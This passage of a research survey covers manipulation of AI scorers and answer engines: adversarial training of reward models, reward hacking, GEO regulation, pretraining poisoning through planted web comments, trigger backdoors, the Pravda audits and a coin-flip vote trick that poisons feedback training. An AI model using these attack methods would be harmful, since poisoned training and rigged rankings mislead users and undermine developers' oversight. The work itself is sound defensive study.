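A detector's flag can harm an individual writer in ways that go beyond a lost place in a ranking. Visokay and colleagues recount that in October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review, days after the award, because a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of the story as AI-generated. The writer denied using AI, and the review had reached no conclusion when Visokay and colleagues wrote their account.

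Even a correct flag does not establish wrongdoing. Google's policy, as *SlopShape* describes it, targets mass-produced pages whose main purpose is to manipulate rankings rather than help users, whether people or software wrote them. A text classifier can't observe that purpose. Chu and colleagues therefore advise against using GEO-Flag to block or remove pages automatically. Yu and colleagues' system does demote flagged listings, but it records which persuasive device triggered each flag, so a seller knows what to contest.

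## Reducing exploitation through training, ranking and platform rules

An operator that knows what its scorer over-rewards can retrain the scorer, change how it uses the scores, or set rules for the people who write the content. Retraining is the natural first step because it addresses the fault directly, but it requires access to the model's parameters, which an operator renting an AI judge from another company usually lacks.

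### Training on altered texts

Tamber and colleagues use adversarial training, which exposes a model to attacks during training. They take each text in the training data and alter it in a way that shouldn't improve it, such as scrambling letters or inserting an unrelated sentence. The scorer then pays a penalty if the altered version scores higher than the original:

loss = ordinary training loss + λ · max(0, s_altered − s_original)²

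The constant λ sets the penalty's weight. If the altered text scores 0.5 points higher, the penalty is 0.25λ, and if it scores 1 point higher, the penalty is λ, so training concentrates on the worst cases. An altered text that scores lower adds no penalty, since the damaged text may deserve a lower score. For search models, the researchers add a rule that pasting the user's query into an irrelevant passage must not lift that passage above a relevant one.

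They tried several kinds of alteration separately, then combined four: typos and repeated words, HotFlip's computed word swaps, inserted text, and small shifts in the numbers that represent each word inside the model. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded before and after the combined training.

| Attack | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, repeated and reordered words | 99.7 → 93.5 | 94.2 → 80.8 | 93.3 → 62.7 |
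| Word swaps computed from the scorer's internals | 100 → 100 | 97.9 → 94.5 | 95.3 → 64.7 |
| Plausible word swaps proposed by a language model | 100 → 100 | 93.8 → 92.4 | 99.3 → 97.0 |
| Unrelated sentence inserted | 31.2 → 10.4 | 21.1 → 0.3 | 2.3 → 0.03 |

Training nearly eliminated the inserted-sentence problem in rerankers and reward models, with little loss of accuracy. The reward model's average score on two public benchmarks fell from 63.3 to 62.9, while both search models improved slightly. The reward model took about 36 GPU-hours to train and the reranker about 160.

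For an operator worried about sellers, the plausible word swaps matter most, because they leave the text fairly readable and the attacker needs only the model's scores. Combined training barely reduced the swaps' success rate, but it made the attacker search longer. On the reward model, the average search grew from 49 steps to 83, or from about 12,000 scored versions to about 21,000 at 256 trial versions per step. Either search is far beyond a seller who can test only a few dozen versions a month.

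Protection against one attack doesn't always carry over to others. Reward models trained on typos also became harder to fool with word swaps, and those trained on inserted sentences gained some protection against typos and swaps. But rerankers trained on typos became slightly easier to fool with inserted sentences, and every HotFlip attack succeeded against rerankers trained on insertions. An operator should therefore test a hardened scorer on attacks it wasn't trained on. Using a larger model doesn't remove the need for this work. In one family of reward models without adversarial training, an inserted sentence raised the score in 0.5% of trials on the 1-billion-parameter model and 2.0% on the 8-billion-parameter one.

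The test also needs a large enough search, because training can make failures harder to find without removing most of them. Tamber and colleagues attacked a retriever with typos before and after training it heavily against them. When the search was limited to 8,192 trial versions, the attack succeeded 72% of the time before training and 9% afterwards. With up to 131,072 versions, it succeeded 99.7% of the time before training and 78% afterwards.

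Hardened reward models also gave better results when the researchers used them to train language models. An AI judge preferred the answers of these language models in about 46% of comparisons and those of models trained with an ordinary reward model in 39% to 43%, with the rest tied. The models trained with hardened reward models also drifted less from their starting point, which is consistent with less reward hacking. The gain is modest, and the judge may itself over-reward some features. The experiment also tested only the training of language models, so it doesn't show how well a hardened ranker would resist manipulation by sellers.

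### Training a model to find the faults

In the method above, someone has to choose the alterations. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, instead train a language model to find faults that nobody has listed. Their method, Adv-RM, uses a second reward model as a rough check on quality. The attacking model earns

R_target − λ · R_other

as long as the target reward model scores its response above the average for ordinary responses. Suppose λ is 10. A response that scores 1 on the target and −2 on the other model earns 21, while a good response that scores 1 on both earns −9. The attacker therefore learns to write responses that the target likes and the other model strongly dislikes.

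The researchers keep only responses on which the two models disagree unusually strongly. They pair each one with an ordinary response and always label the ordinary one as better, so nobody has to label the pairs by hand. They then add about 1,000 such pairs to the training data and retrain the reward model.

The attack worked on three leading reward models. Human annotators confirmed that the higher-scoring response was worse in 100% of sampled pairs for a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, 83% for a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model and 79% for a 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model. Each model had a different weakness. Skywork gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, the smaller Nemotron gave high scores to long texts despite gibberish in the middle, and the larger Nemotron rewarded text without punctuation.

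After two rounds of retraining, the attack stopped working. Language models trained on the hardened reward model stayed better than their starting point for two to three times as many training steps as usual. In a simulated test, the best quality they reached was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was stability. The process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training, a difference of about $900 if a GPU rents for $2 an hour.

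Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made Adv-RM's results worse, probably because the pairs resemble each other and the reward model overfits to them. The method also can't find a fault that both reward models share, because it looks for disagreement between them. If both over-reward a confident tone, for example, the attacker gets no reward for using one.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, avoid the need for a second reward model. They take a language model trained to prefer bad responses and use the reward model to steer it word by word towards a high score. They choose only among likely next words, which keeps the text fluent and so more like something an outsider might publish. They create these variants only for the 5% of training pairs expected to influence the reward model most, then add the variants that fool it to the training data. On average,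 this made reward models more resistant to padding, repetition, capital letters and misspellings. The method relies on the language model to produce text that really is bad, so an operator should have people check a sample.

### Training on changes in quality

The methods so far teach a scorer to ignore tricks, but a scorer can also give too little weight to substance, as in the earlier audit example. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a method meant to fix both problems.

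A language model lists the attributes that should determine how good an answer to a given question is, such as accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites answers to make one attribute better or worse, and the reward model trains on the resulting pairs. For example, the language model might replace the measured boiling time on a page about a kettle with a wrong one, and the reward model would learn to score that version lower.

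To discourage attention to style, Crome reuses pairs of answers with an unrelated question and labels them as ties. If the question is about cat food, neither kettle page answers it, so any difference in their scores must come from something irrelevant. The penalty for such a pair is

−½ [log P(A beats B) + log P(B beats A)]

which is lowest when both probabilities are 1/2. Nobody has to know in advance which stylistic features the model over-rewards, whereas the targeted retraining with RewardExplainer described earlier needs a list.

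On the public test RewardBench, Crome raised the accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter model that compares answers directly from 81.2% to 87.8%. RRM, a rival method that adds comparisons with answers to other questions, reached 82.5%. With a model that scores each answer separately, Crome led RRM by less overall (85.5% to 83.5%) and trailed it on hard chat questions (65.8% to 69.2%). On a second test, which alters answers without changing their meaning, the direct-comparison version of Crome beat its rivals on 21 of 23 kinds of alteration. Most of the fragility remained, however, since its accuracy there was 19.8% lower than on RewardBench, compared with a drop of 21.5% for RRM.

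Crome also depends on the language model that writes the examples. If that model treats technical terms as a sign of accuracy, the reward model will learn the same mistake. Human labels have a similar limit. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that a method can separate real quality from irrelevant features if labellers differ enough in which irrelevant features sway them. But if every labeller rewards the same irrelevant feature, their choices don't distinguish it from quality. An operator whose labellers all like a confident tone needs outside evidence, such as checked facts or what happened after people acted on the answer.

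The tests of these methods used typos, padding, gibberish and mechanical changes. None used product pages that a copywriter had tuned to the scorer, which are a marketplace's main worry. An operator should therefore rerun its own counterfactual pairs after retraining, and keep the new model only if polishing a page without improving its substance raises the score by less than before.

### Changing how the scores are used

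An operator that can't retrain its scorer, or still sees exploitation after retraining, can change the scorer's inputs or how it uses the results. Four such changes differ widely in how much evidence supports them.

| Change | Evidence | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite every item neutrally before scoring | Tested on product listings | One model call per item, repeated when the item changes | Can drop facts, keeps false claims |
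| Require diverse sources | Proposed, with indirect evidence | More retrieval, plus work to find out who controls each source | One seller posts under many names |
| Combine several unlike scorers | Tested in training language models | One scoring run per scorer | The scorers share a taste |
| Limit feedback to outsiders | Indirect evidence from attack budgets | Honest authors learn less too | Outsiders practise on a public model |

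Neutral rewriting has the most direct support. As described earlier, it pushed nearly all of CORE's successful attacks back out of the top three, but also demoted 4% of the honest listings checked. With rewriting, the scorer never reads the seller's own wording. Training a scorer to give paraphrases similar scores is a different defense, which Tamber and colleagues found did little against word swaps and insertions. The rewriter may change the substance, which Srivastava and colleagues also warn can happen with paraphrases. If "boils in four minutes when half full" becomes "boils in four minutes", an honest seller's page becomes misleading. Software can catch some of these errors by comparing the numbers and product names in both versions. The rewriter also reads everything the seller wrote, so the operator should remove hidden text first.

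Requiring diverse sources can backfire if the operator counts websites. In the search-agent tests described earlier, fabricated pages did better when they looked like independent sources. Requiring answers to cite three different domains would give a coordinated campaign more places to appear. The operator needs to count independent authors, for instance by treating accounts that repeatedly promote the same clients as one source.

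Search results also vary with the wording of the question. In *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put 30 questions to seven OpenAI and Gemini models and then asked them again in different words. On the Gemini models, the set of cited domains changed for every question. An operator could use this variation to admit fewer planted pages, by running several wordings of each query and keeping only pages that appear at least twice. Suppose a planted page appears in 30% of searches, independently each time. With three searches, it would get through 22% of the time under this rule, compared with 66% if the operator pooled all the results. The rule would also drop useful pages that match only one wording.

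Combining scorers works best when their faults differ. If a trick adds 0.6 points on one scorer and nothing on another with the same scale, averaging the scores halves the gain, and taking the lower score can remove it. Bukharin and colleagues found that attacks transferred little or not at all between the large reward models they tested, which supports combining different models. But they also cite earlier work in which groups of reward models slowed reward hacking without preventing it. The rewritten papers discussed earlier kept much of their gain with a reviewer that had not been used in rewriting them, so AI judges probably favour some of the same features.

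Disagreement between scorers is more useful for flagging possible attacks than for routinely lowering scores. Bukharin and colleagues found almost no correlation between disagreement and quality among ordinary responses (−0.05), but a strong negative correlation among responses written to attack the reward model (−0.70). Subtracting points for every disagreement would therefore mostly add noise, while sending the most extreme cases to a person could catch attacks.

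In the searches with different budgets, cutting the number of trial versions by a factor of 16 reduced the attacker's successes by about a quarter against the ordinary retriever and by almost nine-tenths against the hardened one. Limiting feedback may therefore help much more after retraining. This is only a rough guide, since the smaller search still allowed thousands of attempts, and a patient seller can use many accounts. An operator can also show authors a broad grade instead of an exact score, which hides the small gains that guide a search.

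### Google's rules for AI answers

A scorer's operator can also punish manipulation. In May 2026, Google updated the definition of spam in its search policies. The definition already covered deceiving users or manipulating search systems into ranking content highly, and it now also includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" (Schwartz, *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*). The change clarified the policies' scope, and the listed offences are mostly familiar from ordinary search. Google may rank offending sites lower or remove them from results.

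Several of those offences match methods that outsiders use against scorers. The policy bans white text on a white background, which covers many hidden instructions. Its ban on mass-produced pages would cover a campaign like the one for the wristband. The policy also restricts outside content placed on a well-known site mainly to benefit from that site's reputation, although such pages are not subject to the same manual penalties in the European Economic Area.

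The rules are weaker against other methods. Rewriting an accurate page in a more authoritative tone breaks no listed rule. The penalties also fall on websites, so a seller who plants a comment on Reddit or posts from a disposable account may have little to lose. The penalties apply only to Google's own results, so a page that Google removes can still reach another company's chatbot.

*留给GEO的时间不多了 AI推荐需更可信* (寻空, 2026) reports that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek said on 17 October 2026 that its new search service for developers would filter out GEO manipulation and low-quality AI content. 寻空 points out that the announcement doesn't prove the filter can recognize every kind of manipulation. An operator that buys such a service should test it with its own planted pages.

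### China's response to the wristband broadcast

After the March 2026 broadcast about the Apollo-9 wristband, Chinese authorities mostly looked to existing law. GALA's *Regulating AI Marketing in China*, an article from a network of advertising lawyers, lists three laws that could apply. The Advertising Law bans false claims and requires sellers to identify advertisements, the Anti-Unfair Competition Law covers fabricated transactions and reputations, and the consumer protection law gives buyers a right to truthful information. AI companies must also keep their services' content lawful and truthful.

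GALA expected enforcement to follow because the same annual programme had attacked digital advertising abuses about ten years earlier, and several years of investigations and new rules came afterwards. But some of the actions the article presents as a rapid follow-up to the broadcast began before it. The programme aired on 15 March, but China's annual political meetings had discussed AI legislation earlier that month, and a government research academy had begun work on standards early in the year.

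Industry bodies responded with voluntary measures. 范 (2026) reports in *影响AI答案的红线在哪？* that more than 40 organizations issued an initiative for responsible GEO in April, and that a guide sorting nine kinds of risk by severity followed in June. The report is not independent, because the research and consulting arm of 范's newspaper initiated the project and helped write the guide. The national standards that Pentzek describes are also voluntary.

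The trade continued, and *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), a June investigation by the Beijing newspaper 北京青年报, found that the publicity had made more people aware of the service. Vendors that once offered to influence AI answers now spoke of "source management" and of helping models understand a brand accurately. This suggests that exposure and voluntary promises were not enough, though three months is too short a time to conclude that the law can't work.

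The type of offence affects how much a regulator has to prove. In *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界*, 陈 and 朱 (2026), two competition-law scholars at Nankai University, argue that an invented ranking can count as false advertising even if no AI system ever cited it and no buyer lost money. Regulators can therefore act on the article containing the ranking alone. To claim that a seller unlawfully disrupted an AI service, they would need repeated tests over time, records of unusual citations, and logs of what the seller posted and when. The scholars recommend requiring sellers, vendors and platforms to keep such records.

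### Labels for commercial influence

In a position paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Wen and colleagues object to GEO even when every claim is true. An ordinary search page usually marks paid results, but an AI answer may draw on a sponsored review or a planted forum post and present its content as neutral evidence. The researchers want the answer itself to carry a label when its sources have a material commercial tie to what it recommends.

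They concede that labels will sometimes be wrong and that a wrong label could make readers distrust an accurate source. They would therefore apply a label only when there is a clear signal, such as a tracking code that earns the publisher a commission on sales or a tag that marks a link as sponsored. They would also test different wordings on users and note that a commercial tie doesn't make a claim false.

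But honest publishers supply most of those signals themselves, and a seller who pretends to be an ordinary Reddit user will not add a sponsorship tag. Wen and colleagues warn that firms that hide their motives can already outcompete those that advertise openly, and a label based on self-declared signals could make that worse. They also propose that platforms demote sources caught hiding paid influence. Without such enforcement, labels would mainly mark advertisers who already disclose their sponsorship.

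Wen and colleagues also worry about concentration. When many people rely on a few answer engines, a small change in which pages an engine retrieves can redirect a great deal of attention at once. Citations help only partly, because readers see the sources the engine used but not the ones it passed over. They propose a panel that explains why an answer used its sources, a button that shows alternative evidence, and regular audits by outsiders. An auditor would put the same questions to several engines daily for two weeks and then weekly, which they estimate would cost $50 to $300.

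These audits could conflict with limits on feedback. GEO vendors also query answer engines repeatedly to see which pages get cited, and Google treats unauthorized automated checks of search rankings as spam. Blocking all such queries would hinder vendors, but it would also leave the public reliant on what the companies choose to disclose. Giving approved auditors access, as the position paper suggests, would avoid this.

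### The dispute over whether GEO is legitimate

Defenders of GEO say small sellers need it. An official of a Beijing digital-industry association told 北京青年报 that many GEO buyers are small or new brands that can't afford to advertise on the big platforms and are seldom mentioned by AI systems unprompted. GEO can also make pages better, such as when a seller corrects an outdated price. According to 陈 and 朱, a firm that publishes true, checkable information to help AI systems find it is engaging in ordinary competition, and repetition alone does not make this unlawful.

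Critics reply that much of what vendors sell does little for the reader. Huang, Cheng and Zeng (2026), who want to preserve GEO, partly agree. In *Responsible Generative Engine Optimization*, they say that most existing methods make adversarial changes that can lower a page's quality. Their alternative aims to raise rankings, keep the facts consistent and make readers feel less manipulated. But that last change is an improvement only if the page is also less manipulative. Critics object to pages that look less like advertising but are still advertising.

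The small-seller argument also has weak points. Large firms can buy the same service with bigger budgets. The official quoted by 北京青年报 added that makers of health products, physiotherapy devices and cosmetics are especially keen customers, because margins are high and industry standards are immature. People who buy these products have particular trouble judging the claims made about them.

Wen and colleagues distinguish benign optimizers, who keep claims accurate and verifiable, from malicious ones, who invent statistics and endorsements. This distinction settles the clear cases but not the one that 陈 and 朱 describe as harder, in which a seller repeats selected facts across many sites until an AI system reaches a one-sided conclusion. Each statement may pass a fact-check even though the overall impression is wrong.

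An experiment could separate useful optimization from manipulation by measuring which buyers get the extra recommendations. Suppose a tester writes 200 shopping requests, half of which a kettle satisfies. Before its product page is optimized, the answer engine recommends the kettle for 20% of the requests it suits and 10% of those it doesn't. If those rates become 40% and 10%, the new page has helped the engine recommend the kettle to the right people. If they become 40% and 30%, the page has mostly made the engine more likely to recommend the kettle regardless of fit. With 100 requests of each kind, a rise from 10% to 30% would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

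The tester should also tell some buyers that the seller paid for the content and see whether they choose differently. If they do, part of the page's success came from hiding the seller's role. To test the small-seller argument, researchers could give the same service to small and large firms in one market and measure whether the small firms still gain.

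## Checking how outsiders' content and votes enter training

When a platform removes a planted page, AI search answers stop using it once the search index updates. But a crawler may have saved a copy months earlier. If a model trains on that copy, it keeps what it learned until further training changes it, because nobody can delete one claim from a model's parameters the way a search company deletes a page from its index.

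Outsiders' content can enter training by four routes. Crawlers collect web pages for pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Quality filters choose which of those pages to keep. Developers may later train on users' votes and AI judges' verdicts.

### From a web comment to a training document

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment left on someone else's web page would reach a training set. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on. In the saved copies, they replaced real comments with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, then ran the pages through the filters used to build Dolma 3, an openly documented training set.

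| Step | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and so on | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |

Multiplying these shares gives 0.13%, so an outsider who picked pages at random would have to try about 190,000 to get 250 comments into the training set. But an outsider can see which pages have comment sections. About 4% of comments on those pages would get through, so about 6,300 comments would be enough. The real number is probably higher, because Graf and colleagues counted comment sections without testing the sites' spam protection or moderation.

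No advertisements got in, because browsers load them with JavaScript, which Common Crawl does not run. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) describes the same obstacle for Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms that spreads state media content. Common Crawl had saved many Glassbridge pages as empty shells. But the network's paid press releases were in plain HTML, and Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, completed one of them almost word for word.

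A page in Common Crawl's archive may still never enter a model's training data. The archive held nearly 10,000 pages from a Russian site called Reliable Russian News, but DFRLab couldn't get Llama to reproduce any of them. Llama did reproduce an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT that Common Crawl had saved at least 17 times. This test can miss a lot, since a model may absorb a claim without memorizing the article.

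### Quality filters are scorers too

A quality filter scores each page and discards those below a threshold. In the common design that Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) analyse in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, developers train a classifier to distinguish a small set of good documents from ordinary web pages. An ideal classifier would give page x the score

s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

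where p_good and p_web measure how common such pages are in the two sets. A kind of page that is three times as common in the good set scores 0.75. Because only the ratio counts, the highest scores go to pages that are especially unlike the ordinary web, even if they are not typical of the good set. This resembles peak shift in trained animals.

Nait Saada and colleagues found that models trained on pages selected by such filters usually answered test questions better. But they conclude that the score mostly reflects similarity in style and subject, which an outsider can imitate.

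In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested how much a document's style affects its score for educational value. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information the same. Average scores from three widely used filters, which rate educational value from 0 to 5, rose from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6. At a threshold of 3, between 5% and just over 7% of the rewritten documents passed although their originals had scored 2 or lower. Average scores rose in all 26 subject areas they checked with one of the filters.

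That is close to exploiting presentation alone, but the experiment had no neutral rewrite for comparison, and some rewritten documents may have become easier to learn from.

Other filters favour different kinds of text. The filter used to build the DCLM training set learned to give high scores to AI-written instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum that explains things simply. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a test in which this filter ranked text resembling benchmark questions especially high, while the Gaperon project's own filter did not. A seller who writes a page as short questions and answers might therefore raise its score with one filter but not with another.

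There appears to be no published evidence that quality filters favour real GEO pages. Graf and colleagues found that 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed all the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with natural comments. A direct test would take little work, because the GEO-Flag benchmark described earlier contains original, AI-polished and optimized versions of the same pages. A developer could run all three versions through its filter and count the optimized pages that pass when their polished versions do not.

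### AI judges that write the labels

To build the educational filters, developers used a large language model as a judge to rate sample pages. They then trained a much smaller classifier to imitate the ratings, because running the large model on billions of pages would cost too much. If the judge overrates pages with an encyclopedic tone, the classifier can learn the same bias and apply it to the whole crawl.

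Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had master's students score 100 documents using the judge's instructions, with three students per document. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the judge's. The researchers had picked documents whose filter scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

Developers also use judges in reinforcement learning and to label data, as Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026) describe in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*. An outsider's text could enter training through a model's answer. For example, a model in training might search for kettles, find a seller's page and copy its confident comparison. If the judge prefers that answer to a plainer one, its verdict becomes a training label that favours the seller's wording. Some judges make obvious mistakes, even passing answers with little more than an opening line. Nobody seems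 to have documented an outsider doing this deliberately, and measuring it would require a developer's records of what the judge read.

### How much planted text a model needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on text that included planted documents. In these documents, a particular string of characters, the trigger, came just before gibberish. With 250 planted documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise wrote normally. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, which included more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model's.

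These figures don't carry over directly to web comments. The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), while Graf and colleagues' comments were probably about 50 tokens long. To match the total amount of planted text, an outsider would need about 8,400 comments in the training set, which would mean posting more than 200,000 on pages with comment sections. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments would be enough, although Graf and colleagues set that number as the outsider's target.

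A seller also wants to shift a preference rather than plant a trigger, so that the model recommends its kettle to people who ask ordinary questions. Thousands of other pages discuss kettles, and many praise rivals. A trigger string, by contrast, appears almost nowhere outside the planted documents, so the clean text contains little to contradict them. It also has no effect until someone types it.

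Graf and colleagues planted text favouring one of two competitors, such as Citroën over Renault, in the training data of models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. They then measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to a sentence praising the favoured competitor than to the same sentence with the names swapped. When planted text made up 0.001% of the training data, this rate rose from 52.5% to 63.7% in the largest model. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests, only 2.3 points of the increase remained.

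Their results also suggest that the amount of planted text matters more than its share of the training data. About 260,000 planted tokens shifted the smallest model by 9.5 points, and about 280,000 shifted a model trained on 11 times as much text by 11.1. Another comparison from the same experiment shows some dilution. About 600,000 planted tokens shifted a small model by 16.0 points, while 520,000 shifted the largest model, which was trained on almost nine times as much text, by 11.2.

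A shift in a model's preferences can survive instruction tuning when the model knows little else about the subject. In *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues gave Llama 2 13B, which had seen little Chinese, extra training on news articles scripted by the Chinese government, then instruction-tuned it in English. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's. Ordinary Chinese web text also moved the answers in that direction, but less.

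Waight and colleagues also found wording from state-coordinated media in 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training set. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would have missed most of the copies. They think this influence has so far been unintentional.

### Learned or looked up

The best-known dispute about planted training data concerns Pravda, a network of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that published about 3.6 million articles in 2024 and had few human readers. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) describes an audit of ten chatbots using 15 false claims the network had spread. Auditors presented each claim as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request meant to produce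 misinformation. Of 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the claim and 48.22% refuted it. Only 56 (12%) linked to Pravda stories containing false claims.

A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure. They asked four chatbots 13 yes-or-no questions repeatedly from Britain and Switzerland. Of 416 answers, 5% supported the false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually without endorsing it. No answer about a widely covered claim cited a Pravda site. They therefore attribute the citations to data voids rather than to successful manipulation of the models.

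The two rates measure different things. Two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts assumed the claim was true or asked for misinformation, and NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation even if it repeated the claim with a warning. Alyukov and colleagues asked only neutral questions. They adapted five of them from NewsGuard's audit, and by then the chatbots could have found NewsGuard's published corrections. Their 13 questions are also too few to establish a general rate.

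Data voids explain why a chatbot retrieved a Pravda page, but not why the page existed. A network that publishes about 10,000 articles a day will fill many voids without targeting any of them. Alyukov and colleagues have good evidence that Pravda had not changed these chatbots' answers on well-covered subjects, but weaker evidence that flooding the web fails on obscure ones.

Neither audit repeated its questions with search switched off, so neither shows whether a model had learned a claim in training. Retrieval is the likelier explanation for most of the answers that cited Pravda. Some of the articles dated from February 2025, probably after the models' training data ended.

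An auditor can check by asking each question many times with search on and off, in fresh sessions with no stored memory.

| With search | Without search | Likely explanation | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the claim | Does not | The model retrieved it | Block or demote the page |
| Repeats the claim | Repeats it | The model learned it, or agrees with such claims in general | Run the control questions below |
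| Does not | Repeats it | The model learned it, but search corrects it | Check products that run without search |

As controls, the auditor invents false claims of the same kind that nobody has published. Suppose the model, without search, accepts 12% of the planted claims and 10% of the invented ones. Most of its agreement then comes from a general tendency to agree. If it instead accepts 40% of the planted claims and 10% of the invented ones, it has probably learned something about the planted claims, especially if an older model, trained before they appeared, accepts only 10% of each.

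The answer may also change with newer models. DFRLab found 37 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Souly and colleagues saw further clean training gradually weaken one of their triggers, and instruction tuning removed most of the brand preference that Graf and colleagues studied. DFRLab therefore goes too far, as a general rule, in calling a full retrain the only fix once harmful content is in a model's parameters. But neither result guarantees that a particular claim will fade.

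### Votes from one ordinary user

Many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and some developers train on the votes. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows that a user can do damage through this training with only prompts and votes, even though users can't write the answers they vote on.

The user asks the chatbot to flip a coin and reply with a false sentence on heads and a true one on tails, then votes for the false sentence when it comes up. The coin matters because training would change little if the model already gave the false sentence every time, and the user couldn't vote for it if the model never gave it. GPT-5 gave the false sentence in 43% of tries, so collecting 100 of them would take about 230 tries. Adding an ordinary question to the prompt, such as "What is a wag?", helps the model connect the rewarded sentence with that question.

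The researchers simulated these votes and used them to train Zephyr 7B, a small open model. In the main tests, 200 of 2,000 training examples came from the attacker.

- **False facts.** The model learned that a wag, an invented creature, was a real African animal. In two-way multiple-choice questions without the coin toss, it picked the false statement 65% of the time, up from 5%.
- **False financial news.** For claims such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%.
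- **Insecure code.** The model learned to switch off the check that a program is connecting to the genuine website. It picked the insecure version in 53% of multiple-choice questions and wrote it in 60% of open coding tasks.

For the financial news, 100 planted votes were enough to produce a statistically significant effect. When those votes were mixed with 10,000 ordinary examples, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed in any of the main experiments, so a developer who checked only such scores would have missed the change.

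The false facts and news spread much less than the coding habit. When the researchers asked open questions instead of offering two choices, up to 2,000 planted votes had no effect on either. In a preliminary test with 5,000 planted votes out of 10,000, the false content appeared in 16% of open answers. The effect also depended on the training method. With DPO, a common alternative, the researchers report an effect of 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open answers for the invented animal. This is far weaker than the main results, though the researchers call it comparable.

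The simulation put every planted vote into training without filtering, although a real provider might notice hundreds of votes from one account for nearly the same sentence. Searching for "flip a coin" would not be enough, because varied wordings of the prompt worked at least as well. Grouping votes by the claim in the answer would be harder to evade. Someone with many accounts could get past a limit on votes per user. The experiment doesn't show how well any of these filters would work.

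### A provenance checklist

Developers need to record where each item came from before they mix it into a training set, because they can't reliably reconstruct its origin later. They should also record which training runs used it, so that they can remove it from the next run. Some of the checks below come from Graf and colleagues, who suggest treating comments separately from a page's main text and comparing copies of the page from different crawls. Dropping every comment would be simpler but would lose useful answers from honest users.

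| Route | Record | Check before training |
|---|---|---|
| Crawled pages | Address, crawl date, and whether the site's owner or a visitor wrote each passage | Compare with earlier copies of the page. Look for the same claim on unrelated sites, and count independent authors instead of domains. |
| Quality filters | Filter version, score, threshold, and the examples that trained the filter | Score original, neutrally rewritten and optimized versions of the same pages. Have people review those that cross the threshold only after optimization. |
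| User votes | Account, time, full prompt, answer and vote | Limit each account's weight and group votes by claim. Train a small model with and without any suspicious group, then compare its answers to open questions. |
| AI judges' verdicts | Judge version, instructions, and the source of any outside text in the answer | Have people grade a sample without seeing the verdicts. Judge the answers again with outsiders' wording neutrally rewritten, and include some blank answers. |

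## Working out whether exploitation grows over training generations

Planted text that gets past such checks may do more harm in later models than in the first one. A model that has learned an over-rewarded style produces more text in that style. Some of this text can end up in the next model's training data, and the next model may then produce even more of it.

A training generation is one round in which developers train a model on data that earlier models wrote, selected or scored. Exploitation compounds if the share of exploitative content, or the scorer's error, rises from one generation to the next without new effort by outsiders. Exploitation can also grow because more people attempt it. For example, the share of recently modified web pages that GEO-Flag flags has risen since 2023, but sellers kept publishing new pages throughout that period.

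### Retraining on what users pick

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) provides the basic model of this loop. One of its examples is Midjourney, an image generator that shows a user four pictures for each prompt. The user picks one to enlarge, and a public dataset called JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures.

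In the model, each round begins with the generator producing K candidates. A user picks candidate k with probability

h(x_k) / (h(x_1) + … + h(x_K))

where the weight h(x) is e^r(x) and r(x) is the reward the user gets from x. With two candidates, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. The developer then trains the next model on the picks. If K is large and the new model reproduces the picks perfectly, the update rule is

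p_new(x) = p_old(x) · h(x) / H

where p(x) is the probability of output x and H is the average weight of the old model's outputs. Anything above the average becomes more common in the next generation, and anything below it becomes rarer.

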